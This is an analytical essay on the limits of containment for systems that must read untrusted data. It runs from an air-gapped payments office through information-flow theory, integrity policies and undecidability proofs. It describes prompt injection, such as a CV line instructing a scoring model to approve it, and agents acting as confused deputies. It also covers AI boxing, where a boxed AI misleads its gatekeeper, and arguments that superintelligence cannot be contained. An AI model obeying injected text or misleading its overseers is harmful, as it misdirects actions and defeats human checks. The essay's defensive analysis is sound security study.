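# The limits of containment when the threat arrives through data the system must read

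## What containment is and why input is a separate problem

In computer security, containment means limiting, by design, the paths into and out of a system and what the system may do. Engineers apply it to computers that control machinery, to programs they did not write and do not trust, and to artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. The simplest form is to cut every connection. A computer isolated in this way cannot leak secrets or carry out an outsider's instructions, but it cannot do much work either, and most contained systems must read outside data to do their jobs. Such data is mandated input, and blocking it would defeat the system's purpose. An attacker who can write some of that data can therefore reach the system without breaking the containment.

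### An accounts office without a network

Imagine an accounts office that pays its suppliers from a single computer with no connection to the internet. The computer holds the suppliers' bank details and the office's list of orders. Each morning a clerk copies the new invoices onto a memory stick and plugs it into the computer. The computer reads the invoices, compares them with the orders and writes a file of payment orders. The clerk takes the file to the bank, which then sends the money.

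Security engineers call the separation between a computer and the outside world an air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data moves only by hand and under human control. It gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room. An air gap therefore rules out automatic transfers but allows as many manual transfers as the work requires.

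A channel is any path along which information passes into or out of a system. The memory stick is a channel into the office's computer and the payment file is a channel out of it, and the office set up both on purpose. The reader is whatever takes in the invoices and acts on them, which may be a program that opens files, an AI model or the clerk. The invoices are untrusted data, meaning data that someone hostile could have written or altered. Most will be honest, but they are all untrusted because anyone who knows the office's address can send it a bill.

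### Keeping secrets in and keeping influence out

The office wants its air gap to protect both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality here means that the bank details stay inside. Integrity means that untrusted sources do not improperly change trusted data or actions, including which payments go out. A thief who gets the computer to pay a false bill has breached integrity, possibly without learning anything about what the computer holds.

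Early work on isolation dealt mostly with keeping data secret. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a borrowed program from leaking its user's data. He set aside the program that does its job wrongly, since wrong results at least leave evidence. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, observed that "security" had so far meant control over who may see classified information, and proposed extending it to control over who may change information.

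Under the military rule that the report started from, a program may read anything at or below its own level of secrecy and write only at or above that level, so information can move up but never down. In the office, the payments computer is secret and an invoice from outside is public, so the rule lets the computer read the invoice without any further check. Reading it doesn't leak any secrets, but the invoice can still influence what the computer does.

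A computer that reads an invoice must be open to influence from it. In MITRE's definition, a program observes a piece of information when that information makes a difference to the state the program ends up in. Theorists call the absence of such influence noninterference, meaning that changing one class of inputs never changes a given class of outputs. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI systems, describes the classical question as whether variation in a protected input can affect an observable output. When the input is secret and the output is public, an engineer wants the answer to be no. An office that pays invoices needs some influence, since a bill for 400 euros should produce a different payment from a bill for 900. The invoice should affect the amount paid but not the approval rules, and that is much harder to specify than blocking all influence.

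MITRE's report compared a direct threat to an attacker with a knife and an indirect threat to one who poisons the victim's food. Against both, it suggested selective isolation, which meant identifying people who might commit assault, keeping them away, and not hiring them as cooks. This works for someone who can choose the cook, but an accounts office has to take invoices from whoever sends them.

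### Three routes from an invoice to a wrong payment

A harmful invoice can work in three ways. It can exploit a flaw in the software that opens it, contain text that the reader obeys as an instruction, or contain false information that the reader believes.

Some malicious inputs exploit a flaw in the software that reads them. An invoice reaches the computer as a file, and a program has to turn its bytes into names and figures on a page. Such programs are long and contain mistakes. A sender who knows of a mistake can prepare a file that the program mishandles, and in the worst case the computer then runs code the sender chose. The attack doesn't depend on the invoice's wording, and a clerk who looked at the page might find nothing wrong with it. AI systems have such flaws too. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice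 from the US standards agency, lists weaknesses in memory management and authentication among the risks that AI agents share with other software. A similar threat is what Shirey calls active content, which is software bound to a document that runs automatically when someone opens it. The program that opens the document is working as designed, but for practical purposes active content belongs with the flaws because the office can deal with it in the same way, by changing the software or switching the feature off.

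Attackers have also exploited ordinary software through input that it runs as instructions. In an SQL injection attack, named after the standard language for querying databases, text that a visitor types into a web form reaches the database engine as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is the command, so the engine never runs the visitor's text as one.

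Now suppose the office installs a language model on the payments computer to read the invoices. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction. If the office also lets the model write the payment file, it has an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools and takes actions over several steps. NIST defines an agent as at least one generative AI model and surrounding software that equips the model with tools.

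For the model, the office's rules and the supplier's invoice are one text. *AgentSecBench* writes the input as

z = concat(I_T, O_U)

where I_T stands for the trusted instructions (the operator's policy and the user's request), O_U for untrusted observations such as documents, web pages and the output of tools, and "concat" for joining them end to end. The operator can add a note about where the invoice begins and ends. But the note is more text, and the model still computes each next token from the whole of z. That leaves an opening for prompt injection, an attack in which text that an AI model reads as material for its task changes what the model does. In December 2025 David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gave the example of a recruiter whose model scores job applications, and of an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. An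 invoice can carry a line of the same kind. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls this form indirect, because the attacker never has access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. The post suggests that engineers think of the model as a "confused deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider without them talks into acting on the outsider's behalf. The description fits the payments agent well: the sender of an invoice cannot release money, and the agent can.

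A false message can do harm simply by being believed, without a software flaw or a hidden command. A supplier whom the office has paid for years appears to write that it has changed banks. The invoice is in the usual form and matches a real order, so the clerk updates the record and pays. The FBI's page *Business Email Compromise* gives a similar example, a regular vendor's invoice with an updated mailing address. CyberScoop reported that between 2013 and 2015 Evaldas Rimasauskas sent invoices in the name of Quanta, a contractor that built servers for Facebook and Google, and obtained $99 million from Facebook and $23 million from Google. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced his five-year prison sentence in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*. The employees who wired the money handled his invoices the same way they handled genuine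 ones.

An AI reader can make the same mistake. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of the department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, but it cannot tell from the email alone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that cutting the agent off from all outside content as a defence would also make it ignore genuine approvals.

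The idea of integrity is somewhat hard to apply to a system that believes false data. MITRE held that a system has integrity if it can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whatever the quality of that code. On a strict reading, a clerk who follows every step of the office's procedure and pays a thief has kept to the code. Yet the same report lists false data as a threat to integrity, along with the improper invocation of functions and direct modification, which roughly match the three routes. The report also indicates that a defence would need to know, each time a program uses a piece of data, where the data first came from and how it got there.

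More recently, researchers at Google DeepMind have made a similar distinction for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*. They separate "content injection", in which a web page hides commands that an agent then follows, from "semantic manipulation", in which emotional or authoritative-sounding content distorts the agent's reasoning. The two categories can overlap, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that many injected commands also amount to false claims, for instance about who is speaking or what the user has authorised. A rough test is whether the reader's action would have been right if everything in the data had been true. If the supplier really had changed banks, the clerk would have been right to pay the new account, so the clerk's error was believing a falsehood. No fact about the applicant's career would entitle the applicant to decide the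 recruiter's verdict, so the CV is a case of obeying an instruction.

The three routes need different remedies. Programmers can correct a software flaw. A dependable boundary between commands and data, if anyone could build one for language models, would stop the system from obeying instructions in the data, but it would not stop a false bank account from being accepted. To catch that, the office needs to check the account against information from outside the invoice, such as by calling a telephone number it already had. Later sections group the evidence by route because a defence against one may be worthless against another.

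### When the reader is outside the box

The same problem arises in reverse if the suppliers are honest but the office doubts the AI model inside the computer. NIST lists separate risks for hostile data and for a model that pursues objectives its operators did not intend, even though nobody has tampered with it. The model writes the payment file and a short explanatory note, and the clerk must decide whether to take the file to the bank. The clerk is now the reader, and the note is mandated input, since there is little point in running a model whose output nobody reads. All three routes remain open. The file may exploit a flaw in the program that displays it, the clerk may follow the note out of habit, or the clerk may believe a false explanation.

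This is the situation in AI boxing, the proposal to keep a powerful AI system isolated except for a narrow exchange with people. The person who reads the output and could release the system is called the gatekeeper. As with the invoices, cutting cables doesn't help, because the gatekeeper still has to read output that may be hostile. An invoice may also steer the agent into writing a report that misleads the clerk who checks it. SecurityWeek's list of Google DeepMind's six classes includes "human-in-the-loop traps", a name that points to the people who supervise an agent.

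### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every input that its model of the system allows, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It applies to a real machine only as far as the machine matches the model. The policies in MITRE's report, for example, rest on the assumption that someone has already established that each subsystem behaves properly.

One successful laboratory demonstration is enough to show that an attack path exists under the laboratory's conditions, but no number of failures rules out that a cleverer attempt would work. Neither result gives much idea of how often attackers use the path against real targets.

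Experiments on AI models produce rates, such as the share of attacks that changed what a model did. Each rate depends on the model, the defence and the attacks used. If the attacks come from a fixed list, a low rate may only mean that they were poorly suited to beating that defence. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, is a more demanding test, but its failure still depends on the attacker's skill and patience. Experiments also have to count ordinary tasks done correctly, because an agent that ignored every invoice would resist any attack hidden in one but fail to process the invoices.

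Incident records cover real systems and real losses, which no experiment can supply, but they are incomplete. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put 2025 losses from business email compromise, the type of fraud Rimasauskas committed, at $3 billion. CyberScoop noted that the FBI's figures rest entirely on incidents that victims report, and that an unknown number of victims never do. The loss total also excludes false invoices that clerks caught, so it cannot show how often the fraud succeeds.

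Much of the debate about containing AI systems more capable than their gatekeepers rests on argument and on role-play in which a person plays the AI. If the gatekeeper gives in, the game shows that persuasion can succeed under its rules, but a failure to persuade may reflect only the limits of the human player.

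## What information-flow theory proves about systems that must read untrusted data

Most proofs about containment come from information-flow theory, the study of which parts of a computer system can affect which others. Much the same mathematics covers secrets leaking out and untrusted data coming in. For the accounts office, it is fairly clear that no correct payments program can keep its trusted output free of influence from the invoices, so the office can only limit and check that influence.

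### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson's confinement problem is how to stop a borrowed program from leaking its user's data. Ordinary access control, which decides who may open which file, can keep the program away from everything else the user has, but it doesn't stop the program from passing what the user gave it to the program's owner.

He then listed ways the service might leak the data. It could keep the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file that the owner can open, or send a message to another of the owner's programs. It could hide a few bits in the bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running there could detect a signal in the changes in speed.

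Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels use storage that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but can carry more than the customer intended. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers now count storage channels as covert too, and treat the misuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". In Lampson's terms, the office's payment file is a legitimate channel.

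The simplest way to prevent leaks is to isolate the service completely, so that it keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. Lampson thought this rule sufficient but "quite impractical". A program calls the operating system whenever it reads input or writes output, and even innocent-looking calls can leak data. If the customer trusts the operating system, the service may call it, but the operating system must then block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Millen encountered this problem early, at MITRE, just after proving that the core of a secure operating system satisfied the standard military access rules. The system's designer explained that a secret program could signal to a less secret one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but access rules of that kind don't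 represent such a channel.

Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, so that the customer rather than the service determines what goes into them. The owner publishes the prices, the customer calculates the bill, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees, much as firms do with purchase orders. For covert channels, the operating system holds the service to a pattern of activity the customer specified, slowing it down if necessary. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity instead.

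Masking works when the customer can determine the content of a channel without the service's help. The accounts office could set the format of the payment file and when it appears. It could not set the payments themselves in advance, because they depend on the invoices, which it needs the program to read.

Lampson's note set aside the case of a service that does its job wrongly, for which he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. The office cannot ignore that case, because a payments program can send money to the wrong account without leaking anything.

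### How much a channel can carry

An output with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, where log₂ *k* is the number of times one has to double 1 to reach *k*. A yes/no output carries at most 1 bit, a choice among 8 options at most 3, and a choice among 1,024 at most 10. The value of *k* has to include every distinct outcome the receiver can observe. If a yes/no answer can arrive at any of eight distinguishable moments, there are 16 possible observations and the limit is 4 bits.

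The same arithmetic limits how much an invoice can influence who gets paid. If the payments program may only choose among 256 suppliers already on file, its choice of payee carries at most 8 bits, and even a sender who gains complete control of the program can only pick one of those suppliers. If the program may write any 18-digit account number, the field can carry almost 60 bits.

These figures are upper limits, because predictable outputs carry less information and noise destroys some of it. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the capacity of a simple channel per unit of time as

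C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the sender's signals, which measures how unpredictable they are and reaches log₂ *k* when all *k* signals are equally likely. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the signal that remains after the receiver sees the output Y, and E(T) is the average time to send one signal. The maximum is over all probability distributions the sender could use to choose signals.

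A defender can therefore lower the capacity by adding noise or slowing the channel, but both usually make the system worse for honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database where an update succeeds only if every user holding a copy accepts it. A program with access to secrets can signal to a user with lower clearance by refusing updates. Adding random refusals makes the signal harder to read, but it also makes some honest updates fail. With 15 users and a 10% chance that each refuses, an update takes about 5 attempts on average. With a 30% chance, it takes about 210.

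The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* in the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, classes covert channel bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, given the drawbacks of removing them. Where possible, a system should be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

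Millen points out that these thresholds were only guidelines, and that the most valuable thing on a computer may be a 512-bit encryption key. A channel carrying 1 bit per second would leak the whole key in under nine minutes.

Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel with zero capacity can still leak information. Suppose a noiseless channel takes 1 tick to send the first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on, doubling with each bit. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate, *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), shrinks to zero. Yet the first 4 bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Capacity measures only the long-run rate, but a damaging message can be short. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, in which designers state how long a message they will tolerate, how quickly it may get out and how accurately. *A Survey and Taxonomy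 Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only if information escapes fast enough.

A low rate of information flow is at least as poor a guide to harm for integrity as it is for confidentiality. A program that can answer only "pay" or "hold" gives the sender of an invoice at most one bit of influence, but that bit may determine whether the office pays a million euros. Restricting the output helps only if the office has also made sure that it can tolerate the worst permitted answer.

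### Noninterference, and why a mandated input breaks it

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 as a standard that allows no influence at all. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) restates it for a machine that takes actions from several groups of users and programs, called domains. Domain *u* is noninterfering with domain *v* if nothing *u* does can affect what *v* later sees. The test compares what *v* observes when the machine runs a sequence of actions with what *v* observes when it runs the same sequence without *u*'s actions. The system is secure only if the two match for every possible sequence.

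Nobody can try every sequence, so engineers rely on what Goguen and Meseguer called an unwinding theorem, which reduces the problem to single steps. The engineer groups the machine's states so that states in the same group look alike to *v*. States in the same group must give *v* the same outputs. Any action applied to two states in the same group must lead to two states that also share a group. An action by *u* must leave the machine in the same group. If every step meets these conditions, noninterference holds for sequences of any length.

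In the original military setting *u* handles secrets and *v* does not. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, give the integrity version by putting "tainted" data in the place of secret data and "untainted" data in the place of public data. A program *f* takes a tainted input *a* and an untainted input *b*, and produces a tainted output *c* and an untainted output *d*. It has noninterference if, for all *a* and *a′*,

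f(a, b) = (c, d) ⇒ f(a′, b) = (c′, d)

Under this standard, changing the tainted input may change the tainted output but never the untainted output. Some programs should meet it. Li and colleagues mention encryption, where an adversary should have no effect on the random numbers the program uses.

The payments program cannot meet this requirement, because an invoice for 400 euros and one for 900 must lead to different payments. In the formula, *a* and *a′* are the two invoices, *b* is the office's own records and *d* is the payment file, which changes even though *b* stays the same.

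This argument doesn't depend on any bug, and it applies to every input that a system needs for a trusted decision. If the trusted output were the same whatever the invoice contained, the office could give the program a blank page and still get the right payments. A required input therefore violates noninterference by specification. More careful programming cannot restore noninterference, because a program that had this property could not do its job.

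The office could make the program pass the information-flow check by labelling the payment file as tainted. But the bank would still act on the file, so this would only move the trusted decision to the bank.

Noninterference is still worth proving for the parts of the system that don't need to depend on an invoice, such as the list of people who may approve payments and the record of past ones. The proof has to cover indirect influence too. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that sets a trusted variable to "true" only when an untrusted one is true, so the two end up matching even though the program never copies the untrusted value. The compiler for Jif, a variant of the Java programming language that tracks such labels, rejects the program. In the office, a rule that skips the second approval when an invoice contains the word "urgent" would also let untrusted data indirectly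 influence a trusted decision.

Rushby also deals with systems in which influence may pass, but only through a named component. His example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The message body passes through an encryption unit, while the header, which the network has to read, goes around it through a bypass. A proof can establish that nothing reaches the network by any other route. Goguen and Meseguer's first method for such cases was incorrect. Rushby argues that a later theorem by Haigh and Young was also incorrect, and gives his own with a machine-checked proof. Even a correct theorem covers only the routes, and what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is, in Rushby's words, "a separate problem". The office could prove in the same way that invoices affect payments only through one checking program, but it would still have to find out whether that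 program worked properly.

### Biba's three policies

K. J. Biba's 1977 MITRE report describes three policies for programs that encounter less trustworthy data. Each assigns an integrity level to every program and file. Suppose the payments program, the orders and the payment file start at a high level, and invoices from outside are low. All three policies forbid a program to write to anything above its own level, so a low program can never alter the payment file directly. The policies differ in what happens when a high program tries to read something low.

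Under the strict integrity policy, the payments program cannot open the invoice, and a low-integrity program that can open it cannot write the payment file, so the office cannot pay any invoices. MITRE proved that under this policy no chain of programs and files, however long, can carry information from a file to one with a higher integrity level.

The low-water mark policy lets the program open the invoice, and then lowers the program to the invoice's level. Formally, after each reading

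new level of program = min(old level of program, level of file)

The guarantee about chains still holds, but once the program opens an invoice, it can no longer write the payment file. It could have written the file first, but then the payments could not have depended on the invoices. MITRE found this policy "rather disagreeable" because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and must restart to regain access. Designs that reduce an AI agent's privileges after it reads outside content follow the same principle.

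MITRE also considered lowering a file's integrity label whenever a lower-integrity program wrote to it. The program could then write the payment file, but the file would carry a low label. Eventually, everything in the system may drop to the lowest level that anything has touched. The labels would show that corruption was possible but wouldn't prevent it, so somebody would still have to decide whether to send a low-integrity file to the bank.

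Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keeps its integrity level. It is the only one of the three policies that lets the payments program do its whole job, but it loses the guarantee about chains. A low program still cannot write to the payment file, but an invoice can make the high program write the wrong thing there. MITRE made the program responsible for validating what it reads, and looked to program verification to ensure this. The report recommends strict integrity for its intended military system, and the ring policy as a "viable alternative" where strict integrity would be too cumbersome.

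So the office cannot do its job under strict integrity, loses the power to act under the low-water mark, and has no guarantee under the ring policy. Rearranging the fixed levels would not help. If a chain can never move to a higher integrity level, and one runs from the invoice to the payment file, then the payment file can be no more trustworthy than the invoice. The office has to break the chain, distrust its own payment file, or find a way to raise the invoice's level.

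The ring policy also depends on the program deserving its high level. Irvine and Levin (2002), in *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Data Integrity Capacity of Certain Secure Systems*, spell out the condition:

integrity of the component ≥ integrity of the running program ≥ integrity of the data it modifies

They had in mind systems that run ordinary commercial software on top of a carefully verified core. They conclude that such a system, however good its core, is fit only for data that needs no more integrity than the commercial software can provide. Code of unknown quality, "found on the street", should not get a high integrity label. The ring policy requires good reason to trust the reader with hostile text. An office that uses a language model as its reader, and cannot verify how the model will respond, has little basis for giving it a high label.

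### Endorsement

Endorsement means deliberately raising the level of an untrusted input, usually after some check, so that the data is treated as trusted from then on. Li and colleagues explain that practical systems need endorsement because more and more of a program's data becomes tainted as it runs, until the final results may be useless. In their example, a program endorses data from the internet after verifying its digital signature. An office could do this with signed invoices, although a signature only identifies the sender, and the bill could still be fraudulent.

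In the labelling system that Li and colleagues study, each label records whose trust is involved. Code can endorse data on Alice's behalf only if it runs with her authority, so a stranger's code cannot endorse itself for her. But the system does not protect Alice from her own mistakes. If an administrator's program endorses an arbitrary number and then uses it as a table index, the compiler accepts the program.

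*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) examines what security remains once a program contains endorsements. In one example, a server holds new data under embargo. Anyone may request the data, the request states the current time, and the server releases the data if that time is later than the embargo. A requester who lies about the time gets the data early. The comparison is correct, but the server has based a trusted decision on an untrusted value. Askarov and Myers repair this with a checked endorsement, in which the server trusts the stated time only if it is not in the future according to the server's own clock.

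Their general condition, robustness, limits what an attacker can achieve beyond supplying the values that the program endorses. To define it for integrity, they introduce "attacker impact", the set of all attacks that would lead to the same sequence of changes in trusted data. If the set contains every possible attack, the attacker's choice of attack makes no difference. The smaller the set, the more the outcome depends on that choice. A program is robust if the attacker has no influence on trusted data apart from the differences that come from endorsed values. Like most such definitions, this one leaves out attacks that merely stop the program from running.

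Askarov and Myers also give rules that a compiler can apply before the program runs. The rules reject a program that copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable without endorsing it, or that lets an untrusted value decide whether to endorse another. Under these rules, a line on the invoice reading "new bank details already verified" could not determine whether the office accepts the new details. The program could not endorse the account number merely because it matches the one in the covering email, which the sender also controls, unless the programmer had explicitly endorsed the email too.

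The same rules accept a program that endorses an untrusted value with no check at all. They guarantee that untrusted data affects trusted data only where a programmer wrote an endorsement. An auditor can therefore examine a handful of endorsements instead of the whole program, but still has to judge whether each one is sound. If a language model reads the untrusted data, an engineer has to treat its entire output as tainted and put the endorsement somewhere after the model.

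### Why integrity is not confidentiality reversed

Strict integrity is the military secrecy rule reversed, and the formula for noninterference is the same for confidentiality and integrity, with the labels changed. Li and colleagues argue that the resemblance breaks down when a program mishandles data. They compare corrupting a secret to shredding a confidential document, which doesn't reveal its contents. Corrupting trusted data, however, is exactly what integrity is supposed to prevent.

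They illustrate this with a downloaded program that should add two trusted numbers, *a* and *b*, but returns *a* − *a* instead. The result depends only on trusted inputs, so the program satisfies noninterference even though its answer is wrong. A compiler that checks information flow can stop untrusted code from leaking secrets, but it cannot make the code's answers right. One solution they suggest is to treat all output from untrusted code as tainted. Irvine and Levin make a similar point: a secrecy policy does not restrict what a program does to data at its own level, while an integrity policy must also ensure that permitted changes are the intended ones. Lampson left out services that misbehave in this way, but they are a central part of the integrity problem.

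To strengthen integrity, Li and colleagues propose data invariants, which are conditions that trusted data must always satisfy. The Clark–Wilson model of commercial security also rests on invariants. If φ is the condition, a program *f* preserves it when φ(a) → φ(f(a)), meaning that if the input satisfies φ, so does the output. Proving that a program preserves an invariant can be difficult, and for conditions that involve arithmetic it quickly becomes intractable. A simpler method is to run the program, test the result, and keep the old data if the result fails. The trusted data then changes only to values that satisfy φ, even if the program is faulty or hostile.

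This suits a reader that nobody can verify. The office could require every payment to match an open order, go to an account already on file, and stay within the agreed price. If an invoice took over the payments program completely, it could still get a real supplier paid too early or too much, up to the agreed price, but it could not send money to a new account.

But suppliers sometimes change banks, and the office then has to accept a new account. A forged notice of the change can match a genuine one character for character, and when it does, no invariant that refers only to the notice and the office's own records can distinguish the two.

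## Whether hostile input can be recognised before it is acted on: the proofs and their limits

Ideally, an office that checks invoices before endorsing them would use a check that rejects every hostile invoice and accepts every honest one before anything acts on them. Theorists have proved that no such check exists when the input can contain arbitrary programs. A check of the invoice's format can be perfect if the format is simple enough. But however much computing power the office has, it may lack the information it needs to spot false claims.

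### Programs that no checker can classify

Some document formats can carry small programs, so an invoice may contain one. Before running it, the office would like to know whether it will do harm. The main obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of finding a procedure that can tell, from any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program G that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would stop, G runs forever, and if it would run forever, G stops. Given its own text, G would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in finite time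 for every case.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, credit Cohen with showing that virus detection is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it is a virus. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for proof that its checker has certified it as safe, and performs a forbidden action if it finds any. A checker that never certifies a harmful program cannot certify this one. The program therefore never performs the action, so the checker has failed to recognise a harmless program.

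Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the halting problem to AI, and a journal version followed in 2021. They consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and then acts on the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that R will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D) that gives the right answer for every program and every input. To show that there is none, they define a program with two steps:

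HaltHarm(T, I): run program T on input I, then harm people

T runs in isolation and cannot hurt anyone, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on input I. Applying the procedure Harm to HaltHarm would therefore determine whether T stops on I, for any T and I. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

In this proof the program stays the same and only its input, the pair (T, I), changes. The result therefore applies to a reader that nobody has tampered with, provided the reader can do harm and will carry out any computation its input describes. If the office's payments program ran whatever code the invoices contained, the office could know every line of the program and still have no general way to tell which invoices would make it do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, would be such a reader.

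### What a checker can still guarantee

The usual objection is that the theorem covers arbitrary programs and demands the right answer in both directions. A checker that may refuse whatever it cannot verify doesn't face the same obstacle. Pérez-Acle gives the condition as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

where P is the set of all harmless programs, O is the set of programs that the checker has to accept, and A is the set that it does accept. The checker doesn't need to recognise everything in P. It needs a set A that it can recognise, that includes everything in O and nothing harmful. Some working systems already operate this way. The eBPF verifier, which examines extensions to the core of an operating system, admits only those it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof of its safety, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

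Such a checker rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving a conjecture that was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. An accounts office doesn't need that program, but the proofs don't establish how much useful software a strict checker would refuse in practice.

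Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, as they do for train scheduling, but argue that this won't help with superintelligence. A machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would take the state of the world as its input, and they think that rules out the necessary restrictions. Their theorem doesn't establish this claim. A general-purpose programming language allows programs that nobody can verify, but people can still use it to write programs that can be verified. Amer and colleagues point to an operating-system kernel that engineers have proved correct. The definition of "containable" also requires the control strategy to allow every harmless run. A machine forbidden to do anything is useless, but it is contained in the everyday sense. The theorem therefore rules out perfectly separating harmful from harmless runs, but leaves open how much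 a cautious checker could safely allow.

Amer and colleagues prove a more general result about filters on a language model's output. If the model can produce any string of characters, an error-free filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether a string breaks the rule. Otherwise, every filter that blocks all forbidden strings also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The same reasoning applies to invoices, since a sender can also write any string.

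Infinitely many false alarms may be less of a problem in practice than they sound. A filter could pass a finite list of approved strings and block everything else. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of ordinary traffic, some such list keeps the false-alarm rate below any chosen level and lets nothing forbidden through. Compiling the list is the hard part, because no single algorithm can do it in every case when the rule is undecidable.

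A filter may look very accurate on ordinary traffic and still be expensive if it lets some hostile input through. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the filter half the time, and each success costs 100,000 euros. Amer and colleagues' formula then gives an expected loss of at least 0.001 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 50 euros per invoice, however well the filter handles honest invoices.

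Time limits also change the problem. Whether a program does harm within an hour is decidable, because the checker can run it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case, because a program can obtain the checker's verdict on itself and then do the opposite. In a simulation, Pérez-Acle set eight checkers against programs written to defeat them. The one that ran each program for the full time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong.

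Random programs were much easier to judge. Of 2.2 million tested, 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones at the greatest program length tried, but running them for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is rare with ordinary programs but certain with programs written to defeat the checker. An office that reads mail from strangers should plan for messages written to defeat its checks.

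Stopping a harmful action as it happens is often easier than predicting it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on named actions perfectly if it sees every action and can block each one. In the office, a monitor could stop the payments program from opening a network connection, however an invoice had changed the program's behaviour. But it can't block wrong payments in the same way, because the program's job is to write payment orders. Whether an order is harmful depends on its content, so the monitor would have to judge each one, which brings back the original problem.

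### Formats that a program can fully recognise

Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec) start with the format of the input. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues treat the inputs a program should accept as a formal language, which is a set of strings. The code that reads the input must be a recogniser for that language, accepting the strings in the set and rejecting all others. If it isn't, a crafted input can make the program perform computations its designers never intended. The researchers call the bugs and features that make this possible a "weird machine", and an exploit is in effect a program for that machine.

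The difficulty of recognising valid input depends on its format. If an invoice is a fixed-length record with a supplier number, an order number and an amount, a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can check it. If the invoice can contain sections within sections, to any depth, the recogniser also needs a stack to keep track of where it is. If one field gives the length of another, the recogniser must be more powerful still. Most network protocols and many file formats contain such fields, according to Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. All these formats are decidable, meaning that a recogniser can always finish with a definite yes or no.

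The most expressive formats are as expressive as programs, and no recogniser can give a correct answer on every input in such a format. Sassaman and colleagues include PDF in this group, partly because it can carry JavaScript. This is a problem for an accounts office, which receives many invoices as PDFs.

An office that uses one program to check an invoice and another to read it needs the two programs to agree. If the checker reads an amount of 400 euros and the payments program reads 900, the check is worthless. Researchers found that different programs could read the same digital certificate, which is meant to identify a website, as naming different sites. Some of these differences would have let an attacker claim a certificate for any site. An algorithm can determine whether two grammars describe exactly the same inputs for the simpler formats, including nested ones without ambiguity,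 but for more complex formats that question is undecidable too.

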